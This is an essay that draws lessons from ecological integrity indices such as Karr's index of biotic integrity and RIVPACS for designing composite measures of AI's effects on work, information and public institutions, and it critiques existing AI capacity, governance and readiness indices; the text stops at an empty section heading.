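# Composite measures of AI's effects on society: lessons from ecological integrity indices

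## How ecologists came to score a river's life with one number

A composite index combines several measurements into a single number. The Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Each measurement in an index, such as the number of fish species in a stretch of stream or the hiring rate of young workers, is called a metric. A dashboard shows a set of metrics side by side, with or without a combined score.

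Researchers have many partial measurements of artificial intelligence's effects on work, information and public institutions, but no agreed way to combine them. Ecologists have faced a similar problem for decades. In 1981 the American ecologist James Karr proposed what became the index of biotic integrity (IBI) in *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities*. The IBI turns a catch of fish into a score for the condition of a stream. It was the first multimetric index, a composite index whose metrics are scored attributes of a biological community. Its descendants are now used on several continents, and ecologists still argue over what the scores hide. Their experience applies to AI only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest for comparisons, because an ecologist can often find a similar stream that people have mostly left alone, while a similar economy without AI is much harder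 to find.

### What chemical tests missed

US regulators long judged rivers by their chemistry. Karr (1991), in *Biological Integrity*, traced this habit partly to the courts. In the 1960s the government had to prove that a particular discharge was harming a river, and it rarely succeeded. The 1972 amendments to the Water Pollution Control Act instead required factories and sewage works to keep their discharges within the limits in their permits. Numerical limits were easy to defend in court. Agencies then often measured their progress by counting permits and regulated pipes rather than by examining the rivers.

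The same law had set the broader objective of preserving and, where necessary, restoring the "chemical, physical, and biological integrity" of the country's waters (U.S. Code, *Congressional declaration of goals and policy*). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held a symposium on what that meant, but it produced no clear definition. In 1981, Karr and a colleague, Dudley, proposed one that other ecologists adopted. They defined biological integrity, roughly, as the ability to support a balanced community of organisms like that of the region's natural habitat.

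Water chemistry is a poor measure of the life in a river. A stressor is a human pressure that changes the thing an index measures, and many stressors on streams don't show up in a water sample. When a farmer straightens a creek to drain a field, the creek loses its pools and shade and the fish that need them, but the water may still pass every test. A dam that changes the timing of floods and low water can do similar damage. Chemical monitoring has gaps even where the problem is pollution. Karr pointed out in 1981 that periodic sampling misses short events, that standards for single contaminants don't account for their combined effects, and that nobody can measure everything that might matter.

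Karr cited a later national survey of degraded stream segments, in which chemical problems had reduced the potential for fish in 56% of segments, damaged habitat in 49% and altered flow in 67%. (The shares overlap because one stream can have several problems.) EPA's programmes at the time dealt with neither habitat nor flow. In *Assessing the Condition and Status of Aquatic Life Designated Uses*, Yoder and Rankin (1996) reported a comparison of chemical and biological results across 645 segments of river and stream in Ohio. Where chemical monitoring had found no violation, the biological survey still found damage in 49.8% of cases. Yoder and Rankin worked for the state agency that had developed the biological criteria, and their comparison treats the biological result as correct, so the figure strictly measures how often the two methods disagree. They still disagree too often for the chemical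 result to substitute for the biological one.

In a separate paper, Yoder and Rankin blamed much of the trouble in twenty years of water management on agencies using measures of stressors and exposure as if they were measures of response. The amount of ammonia leaving a pipe is a measure of a stressor, and the concentration downstream is a measure of exposure, but measuring the response requires examining the fish and other organisms. Work on AI has a parallel distinction between exposure measures, which estimate how much of a job AI could affect, and outcome measures, such as employment or wages, which record what has happened.

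### From a net of fish to a score

Biological indices existed before Karr's, but most had a narrow range. The European saprobic system, which dates from 1908, responds mainly to sewage and similar organic waste. Many biologists preferred diversity indices, which combine the number of species with how evenly the individuals are spread among them. These indices don't account for which species are present, and Karr, Fausch and colleagues (1986), in *Assessing Biological Integrity in Running Waters*, described how they can rise while a stream gets worse. If damage removes the rarer species and leaves a few tough ones in roughly equal numbers, evenness goes up, which can raise the index and make the stream appear to be recovering.

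Karr wanted an index that kept such facts separate until the last step. He chose fish partly for convenience. They live in all but the most polluted waters, field crews can identify most of them on the spot and release them, and the public understands a statement about fish more easily than one about algae. Fish also feed at many levels of the food web, so damage to other parts of the stream tends to show up in them. Ohio's figures, which Karr reproduced in 1991, put a fish survey to evaluate one source of pollution at $3,700 and chemical and physical sampling at $8,616 or more, so cost was not the obstacle water managers had feared. The drawbacks are that nets catch some species better than others and that fish move around.

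The procedure starts with catching a representative sample of the whole fish community, not just the species that anglers want. In a small stream, a crew nets about 100 metres, including pools and fast shallow stretches. In larger waters, it stuns the fish with an electric current. Karr favoured early summer, when catches vary least from year to year.

A biologist who knows the region then estimates what would live in a stream of that size without human disturbance, which ecologists now call the reference condition. A headwater stream in Illinois might support 10 to 15 species, and a similar length of a mid-sized river in the same watershed might support twice as many. A catch of 12 species would therefore be respectable for the headwater stream but poor for the river.

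Against that expectation the biologist judges twelve metrics. Six are counts:

- all fish species
- all individual fish
- species of darters, which are small bottom-dwelling relatives of perch
- species of suckers, which also feed on the bottom
- species of sunfish, leaving out the green sunfish
- "intolerant" species, the first to decline as human influence grows

The other six metrics are shares of the catch. Green sunfish are hardy and often take over damaged streams. Omnivores do well when insects become scarce because they can switch to other food. Insect-eating minnows generally decline as omnivores increase. Top carnivores such as bass indicate that the food web has all its levels. Hybrids probably become more common when species lose their separate spawning grounds. The last metric is the share of fish with disease, tumours, damaged fins or other anomalies.

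Each metric gets a plus if its value approximates the expectation, a zero if it deviates somewhat and a minus if it deviates strongly, in the wording of the 1986 manual. Karr converted these grades to 5, 3 and 1 points and added them up, so a stream with fish in it can score from 12 to 60. He suggested five main classes: Excellent (57–60), Good (48–52), Fair (39–44), Poor (28–35) and Very Poor (23 or less). The gaps between classes are deliberate. A total of 46, for example, falls between Fair and Good, so a biologist has to look at the separate metrics to place it.

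### Station 6

One example in Karr's table is Station 6, a headwater site on Black Creek in intensively farmed land in Allen County, Indiana. A sample taken there in June 1975 contained 63 fish of six species.

| Metric | Station 6 | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish species | 6 | zero | 3 |
| Individual fish | 63 | zero | 3 |
| Darter species | none | minus | 1 |
| Sunfish species | none | minus | 1 |
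| Sucker species | none | minus | 1 |
| Intolerant species | none | minus | 1 |
| Omnivores | 57% | minus | 1 |
| Insect-eating minnows | 43% | plus | 5 |
| Green sunfish | 0% | plus | 5 |
| Top carnivores | 0% | minus | 1 |
| Hybrids | 0% | plus | 5 |
| Diseased or damaged fish | 0% | plus | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **32** |

Four plus grades give 20 points, two zeros give 6 and six minuses give 6. The total of 32 puts the site in the class "Poor", which Karr described as a community of omnivores, pollution-tolerant fish and generalists with few top carnivores. A reach of similar size beside a small wood, Wertz Woods, had nine species and 122 fish. It scored 44, or "Fair", the same total as a site on the Fox River, though their grades were different.

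Three of the four plus grades at Station 6 were for the absence of something bad. The site had no sunfish of any kind, so it lost points for sunfish species but got the maximum for green sunfish. When a site has no fish at all, the percentages have no meaning. Karr entered 0 for two such sites near Chicago, while the 1986 manual gives such sites no score.

Karr wrote that he had assigned the values 1, 3 and 5 "arbitrarily", and that the total should serve only as a summary, to be read together with the individual metrics. He hesitated even to publish the class boundaries, for fear that readers would accept them uncritically. His caution was reasonable, because changing the threshold for one metric could move a stream out of its class. Karr and colleagues later set fixed thresholds for several metrics, including a rule that insect-eating minnows must exceed 45% of the catch to earn 5 points.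 The 43% at Station 6 would then earn 3, and if nothing else changed the site would drop to 30, which is still Poor. Jordan Creek in Illinois, Karr's example of an excellent stream, had 42%, and the same change would lower its total from 58 to 56, below the manual's range for Excellent.

The evidence in 1981 was also thin. Karr's table covered twelve sites that he had picked as illustrations, and he had done the grading himself. Stronger support came from a 1988 study of 209 sites near Toronto by an ecologist named Steedman, which Karr described in 1991. Steedman used a ten-metric version of the index and compared the scores with land use, which he had measured independently. The fitted relationship was

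IBI = 30 − 19U + 14F

where U is the proportion of the basin under urban land and F is the proportion of small channels with intact forest along the banks. On this equation ten percentage points more of urban land go with a score about two points lower. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that runs dams, had a more practical result. Its biologists found that the index picked up damage from a release of cold reservoir water in one stream and from a nearly dry channel in another, after general reviews of habitat and water quality had raised no alarm.

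In the same article, Karr compared the twelve metrics to a battery of medical tests and to economic indicators, but added that good health is not a simple function of the test results. He also claimed that the total loses no information because every metric contributes to it, which is true only for a reader who still has the twelve grades. His table for Station 6 is in effect a dashboard with a composite index in the last column, and someone who sees only the total of 32 cannot tell which metrics scored low.

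### The spread of multimetric indices

Other biologists took up the method quickly. By 1986 Karr and colleagues knew of uses in two dozen US states and Canadian provinces, though they considered some of those uses inappropriate. By 1991 the count was over 30.

Ohio gave the scores legal force. The state began systematic surveys in 1980, proposed numerical biological criteria in 1987 and adopted them in 1990 (Yoder, Rankin and DeShon, *Implementation of Tiered Aquatic Life Uses*, 2003). Yoder and Rankin explained that the required scores are based on samples from more than 350 of the least disturbed sites and vary by region and type of site. Ohio also built a separate index for bottom-dwelling invertebrates such as mayflies, with ten metrics each graded 6, 4, 2 or 0. According to *An Introduction to the Index of Biotic Integrity*, a web page adapted from a 1995 chapter by Simon and Lyons,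 some version of that index is in use in almost all US states.

Moving the index to a new place usually meant changing its metrics. California has no native darters and far fewer species per stream, so several of the Midwestern metrics made no sense there. *Modification of an index of biotic integrity based on fish assemblages* (Oberdorff and Hughes, 1992) reworked the index for the rivers of France's Seine basin, and *Applying an index of biotic integrity based on fish assemblages* extended it to a West African river.

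The Water Framework Directive of 2000 requires European Union member states to assess waters by their living communities and to base the overall status on the lowest-scoring element. *Three hundred ways to assess Europe's surface waters* lists 297 biological methods, many of them multimetric, from 28 countries. In *The Biological Assessment and Rehabilitation of the World's Rivers*, Feio, Hughes and colleagues (2021) found official, regular and nationwide biological assessment only in the European Union, Japan, South Korea, South Africa and the United States.

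Versions of the index now exist for algae, water plants, invertebrates and riverside birds as well as fish. Vadas, Hughes and colleagues, in *Assemblage-based biomonitoring of freshwater ecosystem health via multimetric indices*, defend the approach but think that Karr's worry about uncritical adoption has come true. They object that researchers keep building a new index for each stream, lake or wetland, when a smaller number of well-tested ones would allow comparison. An index that closely fits its own region often fails elsewhere. Karr had also tried the idea on land, with birds in isolated patches of forest, and reported only limited success.

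## Deciding what the index should measure

The designers of an index have to define what it measures before they choose metrics. Karr called what he measured biological integrity, but many ecologists and water managers preferred the term "ecosystem health", and in the 1990s their colleagues disputed whether that term referred to anything. The phrase "AI's impact on society" is at least as vague as "ecosystem health".

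### The dispute over ecosystem health

Glenn Suter, a specialist in ecological risk, argued in 1993 that health is a property of organisms. A body has internal controls that bring its temperature back to normal, but an ecosystem has nothing comparable, so in Suter's view nobody can observe its health the way they can count its fish. Another critic, Peter Calow, distinguished a weak and a strong sense of the word "health". In the weak sense, a healthy ecosystem is in its expected condition. In the strong sense, it also has a process that actively returns it to that condition, which Calow thought ecosystems lacked.

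Suter's argument doesn't rule out measurement. It would limit an index to properties that people can observe and care about in their own right, such as the number of trout or the clarity of the water. It would also make a total hard to justify, because the total wouldn't correspond to any property of the ecosystem. (Suter also charged that averaging hides bad values behind good ones, which is a problem even for a well-defined index.)

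Rapport (1995), in *Ecosystem Health*, replied that health is a metaphor, and that nobody who uses it has to believe that a forest is an organism. Ecosystems are only loosely organised, but human pressure can still break that organisation down, and people then lose services they depend on. Rapport added that medicine has fewer firm norms than its admirers think, since heart rate and blood pressure vary a good deal within one person and between people. He described three ways to assess an ecosystem's health:

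- Look for signs of distress, such as fewer species, more disease, smaller dominant organisms and the spread of exotic species.
- Measure how quickly and completely the ecosystem recovers from an ordinary disturbance. Dry grassland already under stress, for example, recovers more slowly from drought.
- Estimate the threats to it from known pressures, as researchers did for acid rain and fish diversity in the lakes of eastern Canada.

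These approaches would lead to indices with different contents. The last one can include measures of stressors, and Yoder and Rankin criticized agencies for confusing those with measures of response. As a safeguard, Rapport required case histories that link a given pressure to later damage.

Rapport accepted that ecosystem health is partly a value judgement and thought the same was true of health in medicine. In his scheme, the public says what it wants to protect, and scientists then work out which activities are compatible with protecting it. Whatever the public wants, a healthy ecosystem must be able to sustain itself, but more than one condition may meet that requirement. The lower Great Lakes have at different times supported mainly large bottom-dwelling fish and mainly small open-water fish. When Rapport wrote, they held a seemingly stable mixture of introduced salmon, alewife and smelt,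 and he left open whether that should be called healthy.

Karr (1999), in *Defining and measuring river health*, also defended the word "health" as shorthand for good condition, as in "a healthy economy", but he kept it separate from integrity. He imagined a line running from places that modern society has barely touched to places where nothing is left alive. Integrity, which he had already defined by likeness to the region's natural community, is the condition at the barely touched end. Health covers more of the line, down to a threshold that Karr set with two tests. Human activity should not reduce a place's long-term ability to supply what people and other species take from it, and it should not degrade other places, such as those downstream.

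Under this definition, a metric belongs in the index if it tracks distance from the region's natural community. People make the value judgement afterwards, when they decide how much distance to accept.

Karr's dispute with the economist Robert Costanza shows why the reference to a natural community matters. In 1992 Costanza had proposed an index that multiplied three desirable qualities:

health = vigour × organisation × resilience

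Vigour measures activity such as plant growth, organisation covers the diversity of species and their connections, and resilience is the ability to resist or recover from damage. Karr objected that on these measures a naturally clear, unproductive lake would score below a nutrient-rich one, and a spruce forest below a tropical forest, although nothing is wrong with either. Sludge worms at a sewage outfall would count as healthy because further disturbance hardly affects them. He compared measuring health by maximum production to measuring economic vitality by gross national product.

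Karr had the stronger argument. Whether more growth or more species is good depends on what a place would normally have, and an index without that comparison will give high scores to the wrong lakes. But his definition works only where someone can say what the natural community would be.

### Three meanings of "impact on society"

Karr's definition does not apply directly to AI. A society has no natural state produced by evolution, and few people would treat the job market or the news media of 2019 as an ideal. Rapport similarly saw no reason to assume that wilderness was always healthy, in the sense of supporting human health and economic activity.

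Designers of an AI index could define impact as departure from an earlier state, or from the state a society would have reached without AI. Every large change would then count, including welcome ones. Designers could instead define impact as harm to stated goals, such as secure jobs or accurate public information, which would exclude changes that affect none of those goals. Or they could define it as loss of human influence, meaning that people make fewer of the important decisions and find it harder to reverse the ones they don't make.

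The choice changes how an index would treat the same facts. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a set of notes on Stanford University's annual report of that name, lists productivity gains of 14–26% in customer support and software development. It also lists a fall of nearly 20% since 2024 in the employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25, while the number of older developers kept growing. If AI caused both, an index of departure would count two large changes and add them together. An index of harm to goals would count the lost jobs as damage if employment for young people is one of the goals, and the productivity gains as progress if output is another. Neither figure would be much use in an index of human influence, which would require data on, for instance, how much of the new code a person reads before release, or whether the firm could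 still maintain its software if the AI became unavailable.

Some possible metrics under each definition are:

| Definition | Work | Information | Public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from an earlier state | Change in hiring by age group | Change in the share of new web pages that AI wrote | Change in the share of benefit claims that software decides |
| Harm to stated goals | Young people who want a job and can't find one | False claims that readers believe | Wrongly refused claims |
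| Loss of human influence | Dismissals that no manager reviewed | News that people see without having chosen the source | Refusals that no official has the power to overturn |

People have to choose the goals for an index, and international agreements offer a starting list. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, for example, covers privacy, fairness, human oversight and effects on employment. Even an agreed list can leave people out if each country applies it only within its own borders. Karr's second test, that human use of a place should not degrade other places, covers cases like his example of irrigated farming in Colorado, which changes the regional weather and sends more pollution from the plains onto the mountains. People who label AI training data can be left out in a similar way. In a foreword to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and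 colleagues, 2026), the philanthropist Vilas Dhar describes such workers as paid by the task and monitored by software, with no minimum pay. A country that used the finished model could meet all its domestic goals without these workers gaining anything.

Loss of influence should have its own metrics because it can happen while other goals are being met. A benefits office might, for example, improve its processing times and error rates by having software decide claims instead of staff. If the office then dismissed the staff who understood the rules, nobody there could challenge the software when it went wrong. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme, in another foreword to the same report, observes that AI enters government through procurement systems, vendor platforms and enterprise software more often than through one visible decision. Influence lost gradually in this way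 would be easy to miss.

The three definitions can be combined if each serves a separate purpose. Stated goals, including human influence, can determine which metrics the index includes. Comparing a society with its earlier state or with a similar place can then help to show how much of any change is due to AI. Karr also treats distance and acceptability as separate questions, but the order is reversed here because a society has to choose its goals before it can tell which distances matter.

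### What existing AI indices count

Most published AI indices do not measure AI's effects on society. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) describes how the main ones choose, group and weight their indicators. For judging effects, it is more useful to sort the indices by whether they measure national capacity, governance, mixed trends, exposure or outcomes.

**Capacity.** The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its OECD.AI Index in February 2026. Its stated purpose is to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have implemented the organisation's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence (OECD, 2026). The index combines 28 AI-specific indicators for member countries, grouped under the Recommendation's five areas of advice to governments: research and development, enabling infrastructure, the policy environment,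 jobs and skills, and international cooperation. The jobs and skills area comes closest to social effects, but the advice behind it is about preparing workers rather than measuring what has happened to them. While developing the index, the OECD listed AI's environmental impacts among the "essential AI enablers" it hoped to capture, although these impacts are effects of AI.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from Stanford, is another capacity index. It covers up to 36 countries with 42 indicators and has three sub-indices: innovation; economic competitiveness; and policy, governance and public engagement.

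A high capacity score shows that a country can build or use a lot of AI. The nearest equivalent for a river basin would be a measure of how much farming and industry it supports. That measure would help predict the pressure on the river, but fish could be doing well in one basin and badly in another with the same score. Likewise, two countries with equal capacity could use AI to train new workers or to stop hiring them. Capacity also resembles vigour in Costanza's index, because more of either looks better, whatever the effect on the rest of the system.

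**Governance.** The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries and jurisdictions on how they govern AI, with human rights as its standard. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, set out its 38 indicators. Thirty-seven of them fall under five dimensions, which deal with the inclusion of marginalised groups, ethics and the environment, workers and their skills, safety and public trust, and the government's own use of AI. Each dimension has three pillars. AI Policy (P) covers laws, strategies and government programmes, CSO Engagement (C) covers the work of civil society organisations and their access to policymaking, and Enabling Conditions (E) covers background facts such as the rule of law and the affordability of devices. After converting the indicators to a scale of 0 to 100, the researchers calculate a score for each dimension:

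dimension score = 0.6P + 0.1C + 0.3E

The overall score is the average of the five dimension scores, reduced for governments with documented uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring or unlawful surveillance. One case reduces the score by 4%, and four or more reduce it by 10%.

On the indicator for labour protections, a country can earn up to 16 points for its legal and policy documents and 6 more for government initiatives. A single binding law could earn all 16 if it covered the required topics and applied across sectors to both government and private actors, with no exemption for defence and security. The law would also have to come out of a consultation and provide for monitoring and a body to implement it. Three initiatives would earn the other 6 points. If AI then put a tenth of the workforce out of work, the country's score on this indicator would stay the same.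 Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their aims, and that it does not measure the real-world impacts of AI on human rights, democratic governance or social outcomes.

Only the penalty directly reflects what a government has done with AI. It applies to 35 countries but is small. A government with four documented cases and a score of 70 before the penalty would still score 63, far above the global average of about 35. Adams and colleagues concede that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well. The penalty also relies on public evidence, so a government that restricts journalists and civil society may avoid it more easily.

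The index still provides valuable information about governance. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a policy framework was active, and that 18% of countries require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. But a regulator who treated these figures as evidence about AI's effects would repeat the mistake of the American agencies that counted discharge permits without checking the condition of the rivers.

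Stanford's AI Index, now in its ninth edition, is a long annual report on research, development, adoption, investment and impact. In the terms used for rivers, it is closer to a dashboard than an index. Besides the figures on productivity and young developers, Business Data Solutions lists two findings from it: an estimate that generative AI tools were worth $172 billion a year to US consumers by early 2026, and a finding that companies' use of AI agents remained in single-digit percentages across nearly all business functions. Adams and colleagues take from the same report a figure of $581.7 billion for global corporate investment in 2025. The report therefore presents capacity, adoption and effects side by side, and readers have to separate them.

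Even a simple count of users needs care. Adams and colleagues, citing the Stanford report, say that 53% of the world's population has used generative AI. In its notes, Business Data Solutions gives 28.3% for the United States and treats Singapore's 61% as unusually high. These figures can hardly measure the same thing, presumably because they use different definitions of use or cover different populations.

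The Iceberg Index measures how exposed work is to AI, while Stanford's AI Economic Indicators track outcomes in the labour market. Outcome measures are this field's closest equivalent to the fish samples used in some ecological integrity indices, though most cover work and leave out information and public institutions.

None of the best-known indices gives a single score for AI's effects across all three areas. Adeleke and colleagues compared their index with six others and describe none of the six as producing such a score. The Stanford report covers impacts but doesn't combine them. A less prominent index of this kind may exist, but there is no established one whose record others could examine.

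### Readiness and national wealth

A readiness score is a poor substitute for the missing index of effects. Readiness indices estimate how well a country could adopt AI or cope with the disruption. They count things that are expected to help, such as broadband and regulation, before anyone knows whether they do. Coping with disruption resembles the recovery that Rapport wanted to measure, but Rapport's measure depended on watching an ecosystem recover from a real disturbance.

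Many of those things cost money, so a readiness score may largely reflect national income. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) partly builds income into its AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 countries. According to the IMF, the inputs include the price of internet access as a percentage of monthly national income per person, a measure that improves if incomes rise and prices stay the same.

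*Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) uses three of the IMF index's four parts, leaving out human capital and labour policy. It averages the scores for digital infrastructure and innovation, then multiplies the average by the score for regulation and ethics. The combined score averaged 0.095 in low-income countries and 0.454 in high-income ones. Across 143 countries, the combined score's rank correlation with income group was 0.849, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Shin also cites a 2026 study by Brik, *Measuring governance or wealth?*, for the conclusion that AI readiness indices closely track national wealth and the quality of government.

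Income does not fully determine a country's score. Within each of Shin's income groups, a country near the top scored two to three times as high as one near the bottom. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* reports on 24 countries whose IMF scores were higher than the complexity of their economies would predict. Rwanda, which has a Responsible AI Office and privacy laws in line with international standards, is the only low-income country among them.

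Levy Yeyati's results in *Are we ready for AI?* (2025) are compatible with Shin's, at least for the IMF index, although he calls the link between income and the individual indices "mostly rather weak". His table correlates GDP only with the parts of six indices that deal with innovation, research or AI development. The correlations run from 0.01 for Stanford's research measure to 0.70 for the IMF's measure of innovation and economic integration. Stanford's tool covers only 36 countries, and a link with income is harder to detect in a small group that leaves out most poor countries.

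Levy Yeyati's comparison of the indices with one another is more informative. The average correlation was 0.47 among five of them and 0.33 after he added two more. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a later peer-reviewed version, gives the same range. Some pairs were much closer than the average. The IMF index and the Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, correlated at 0.93, so if one follows income, the other probably does too. The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI had a correlation of −0.44 with Stanford's Vibrancy Tool. Estonia ranked 5th on the IMF's index and 32nd on one by the news company Tortoise Media, which gives more weight to start-ups and commercial use. Differences in data and in the countries covered explain part of the disagreement, but much of it comes from what each index's designers decided to measure.

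## Setting the reference condition in rivers

A biologist who catches nine fish species at a site can tell little from that number without knowing how many to expect. Karr's adjustment for stream size accounts for only one of the natural differences between sites. *Rapid Bioassessment Protocols for Use in Streams and Wadeable Rivers* (1998), a draft EPA manual, cites a study in which stream invertebrates varied more closely with elevation than with region. Ecologists have several ways of deciding what a given site should have.

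### Four standards under one name

Ecologists long used "reference condition" for several different things. In a 2006 paper, *Setting expectations for the ecological condition of streams*, John Stoddard and colleagues separated four of them:

- Minimally disturbed condition is the state of a stream without significant human disturbance. The word "minimally" allows for pollutants that now reach even remote places through the air.
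- Historical condition is the state of the stream at a chosen date, such as before European settlement or before intensive farming.
- Least disturbed condition is the best state that still exists in the region, given what people have done to the landscape.
- Best attainable condition is the state that the least disturbed sites would reach if landowners and managers followed the best available practices for long enough. It can be no worse than the least disturbed condition and is unlikely to be better than the minimally disturbed one.

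Suppose that a biologist finds 14 fish species in a stream in farming country, and that a site passes if it has at least 80% of the expected number. With invented but plausible expectations, the result depends on the standard:

| Standard | Expected species | Share found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical (before ploughing) | 24 | 58% | Fail |
| Minimally disturbed | 22 | 64% | Fail |
| Best attainable | 18 | 78% | Fail |
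| Least disturbed | 15 | 93% | Pass |

A regulator looking for the worst-managed streams in the county would use the last row, while someone asking how much farming has harmed the stream would use one of the first two. The strictness of the historical standard also depends on the date chosen. If the managers chose 1960, when a town upstream might still have discharged raw sewage, the expected number could be eight and the stream would pass easily.

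### Choosing the least disturbed sites

The US national survey of rivers and streams uses the least disturbed standard. EPA's *National Rivers and Streams Assessment 2018–2019 Technical Support Document* (2023) warns that its reference sites do not represent "pristine" or pre-Columbian conditions. Each site had to pass eight tests of its water and physical habitat, including limits on phosphorus, chloride, cloudiness and fine sediment. Analysts then used maps to remove sites that were too strongly influenced by upstream dams, or that had more than 5% urban land or 15% row crops in their immediate surroundings.

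The limits vary by region because few streams in heavily farmed regions could meet a strict one. For total phosphorus, they range from 20 micrograms per litre in the Appalachians to 150 in the Northern and Southern Plains. A stream with 120 micrograms would pass the phosphorus test for a reference site on the Plains, but in the Appalachians it would count as "most disturbed". Soils and geology explain some of that gap and farming explains some, but a single regional limit doesn't separate the two. Whittier, Stoddard and colleagues tried to allow for natural differences within regions of the American West. They accepted up to 100 micrograms in streams of the eastern Plains but required less than 30 in the western Plains.

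Maryland chose its reference sites using twelve criteria, including streamside vegetation at least 15 metres wide, a channel that had not been straightened and an acceptable rating for scenery. The state still allowed up to 20% of the catchment to be urban. In Steedman's equation for streams near Toronto, that much urban land corresponds to a loss of almost four index points, so a Maryland reference site could already have lost some of its fish.

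In principle, biologists should choose reference sites without looking at the fish or insects. Keeping only the sites with many species would guarantee a species-rich reference condition, and EPA rejects such screening as circular. But for its fish index, the agency dropped reference sites where crews had caught fewer than 25 fish or where most of the fish were non-native. It also dropped six sites with unusually low invertebrate scores before setting the thresholds. These exclusions may be sensible, since a small catch can come from a stream that is nearly too small for fish, but removing only low scores makes the standard stricter.

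A reference site can also score badly for reasons unrelated to the standard. *Rapid Bioassessment Protocols for Use in Streams and Wadeable Rivers* lists natural variation, pollution that earlier surveys missed, and misclassification. The manual advises biologists to re-examine a reference site that repeatedly rates fair or poor. They need to find a physical or chemical reason before removing it, because otherwise they would again be choosing sites by their biology.

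### Grouping similar sites

Once biologists have their reference sites, the simplest way to set expectations is to sort streams into groups that would naturally be alike and compare each test site with the reference sites in its group. They usually group streams by region, and sometimes subdivide the regions by elevation or stream type. They then check that the animals differ more between groups than within them. In Florida, three regions accounted for much of the variation among reference sites.

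Stream size needs different treatment because it changes gradually. Karr and others plotted the number of species against stream size and read the expected number for each size from the plot. In the national survey, EPA built a separate fish index for each of nine regions and used regression to adjust metrics that depended strongly on watershed area.

Grouping is easy to explain, but rivers vary more than its categories allow. A stream at the edge of the mountains may have both upland and plains animals, yet the biologist has to judge it by the expectations for one or the other. Hawkins, Olson and Hill stress in *The Reference Condition* that an accurate assessment depends on matching each site with the appropriate reference conditions.

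### Predicting each site's species

In the 1980s British researchers developed a method that gives every site its own expectation. They called it the River Invertebrate Prediction and Classification System (RIVPACS). Clarke and Murphy (2006), in *Effects of locally rare taxa on the precision and sensitivity of RIVPACS*, describe the steps:

1. Biologists sample invertebrates at high-quality sites of every river type. The model for Great Britain uses 614 sites. At each one a biologist stirs up the riverbed in front of a net for three minutes and then searches by hand for one more, in spring, summer and autumn.
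2. A clustering program sorts the sites into groups with similar animals.
3. A statistical model relates the groups to features of the sites, such as altitude, slope and alkalinity.
4. For a new site, the model uses those features to estimate the probability that the site belongs to each group.
5. The model combines these probabilities with the frequency of each taxon (a species, family or other named group) in each group of reference sites.

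The last step is a weighted average:

pᵢ = Σⱼ Gⱼqᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of finding taxon i at the site if nothing has harmed it, Gⱼ is the probability that the site belongs to group j, and qᵢⱼ is the share of that group's reference sites where the taxon occurred. The stream at the edge of the mountains therefore no longer has to be assigned entirely to one group. Suppose a site has a 75% chance of belonging to group A and a 25% chance of belonging to group B. If a mayfly occurred at 80% of group A's reference sites and 40% of group B's, pᵢ for the mayfly is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

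The expected number of taxa is the sum of their separate probabilities. For four species with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the expected number is 3.0. If the biologist finds two of them, the ratio of observed to expected is 2 ÷ 3.0, or 0.67. A ratio near 1 means the site has about as many of its expected species as an undisturbed site would. The ratio can exceed 1. Finding all four species, for example, would give 1.33.

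UK regulators still use a RIVPACS model, which in their version counts families of invertebrates, to predict reference values for each site, according to UKTAG's *Rivers* (2023), the official description of the method. Water UK / Environment Agency's *Invertebrate Impact Assessment using RICT 2* gives the lower class boundaries for the ratio of observed to reference values: 0.80 for High, 0.68 for Good, 0.56 for Moderate and 0.47 for Poor, with anything lower rated Bad.

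With only four species, though, a ratio of 0.67 would be very weak evidence of damage. If the species occur independently, a biologist would find two or fewer at about 26% of undisturbed sites of this kind. Real assessments use many more taxa, which makes the ratio less variable, but the uncertainty remains considerable. In a worked example based on the River Blithe in England, a spring sample with 16 families had a ratio of 0.65. The software rated the site Moderate, but gave that class a probability of only 42% after simulating errors in sampling and measurement.

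The ratio also depends only on how many taxa are present. Any two of the four species would give 0.67, whether they were sensitive mayflies or worms that tolerate sewage. British agencies therefore calculate a second ratio from the average sensitivity of the families found. The same River Blithe sample scored 0.852 on that measure, below the 0.86 boundary for Good.

### Whether to count unlikely species

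Users of these models disagree about whether to count taxa that are unlikely to occur at a site. The British model counts them all. Australia's version, AUSRIVAS, leaves out taxa with a probability of occurrence below 0.5, because its designers thought they would add more noise than information. Leaving them out does make the ratio vary less among reference sites.

Clarke and Murphy pointed out that ratios close to 1 at reference sites do not prove that a model is better. If biologists counted only taxa that are almost always present, every reference site would have a ratio close to 1, but the index could miss the loss of rarer species. Clarke and Murphy tested different cut-offs on 5,752 sites in England and Wales. High cut-offs generally made moderate and poor sites look better than they did when all taxa counted, probably because pollution-sensitive families also tend to be less widespread.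 However, cut-offs up to 0.7 hardly changed the index's ability to tell stressed sites from reference sites. The choice of cut-off therefore matters more for estimating how bad the damage is than for detecting it.

Prediction is also less reliable when the model uses site features that people can change, such as the channel width, channel depth and share of silt on the bed in the River Blithe example. If a drainage scheme has left a stream narrow and silty, the model may predict the animals of a naturally narrow, silty stream, which would hide the damage. Altitude and distance from the source are safer predictors.

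Neither method has displaced the other. EPA used predictive models for its fish index in 2008–09, then went back to regional groups for the 2013–14 survey and kept them in 2018–19. Both methods depend on the quality of the reference sites, which Clarke and Murphy say is likely to vary a good deal even in the British set. If the reference rivers are slightly damaged, a model built from them will predict the communities of slightly damaged rivers, even if its probabilities are precise.

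### Cutting the classes

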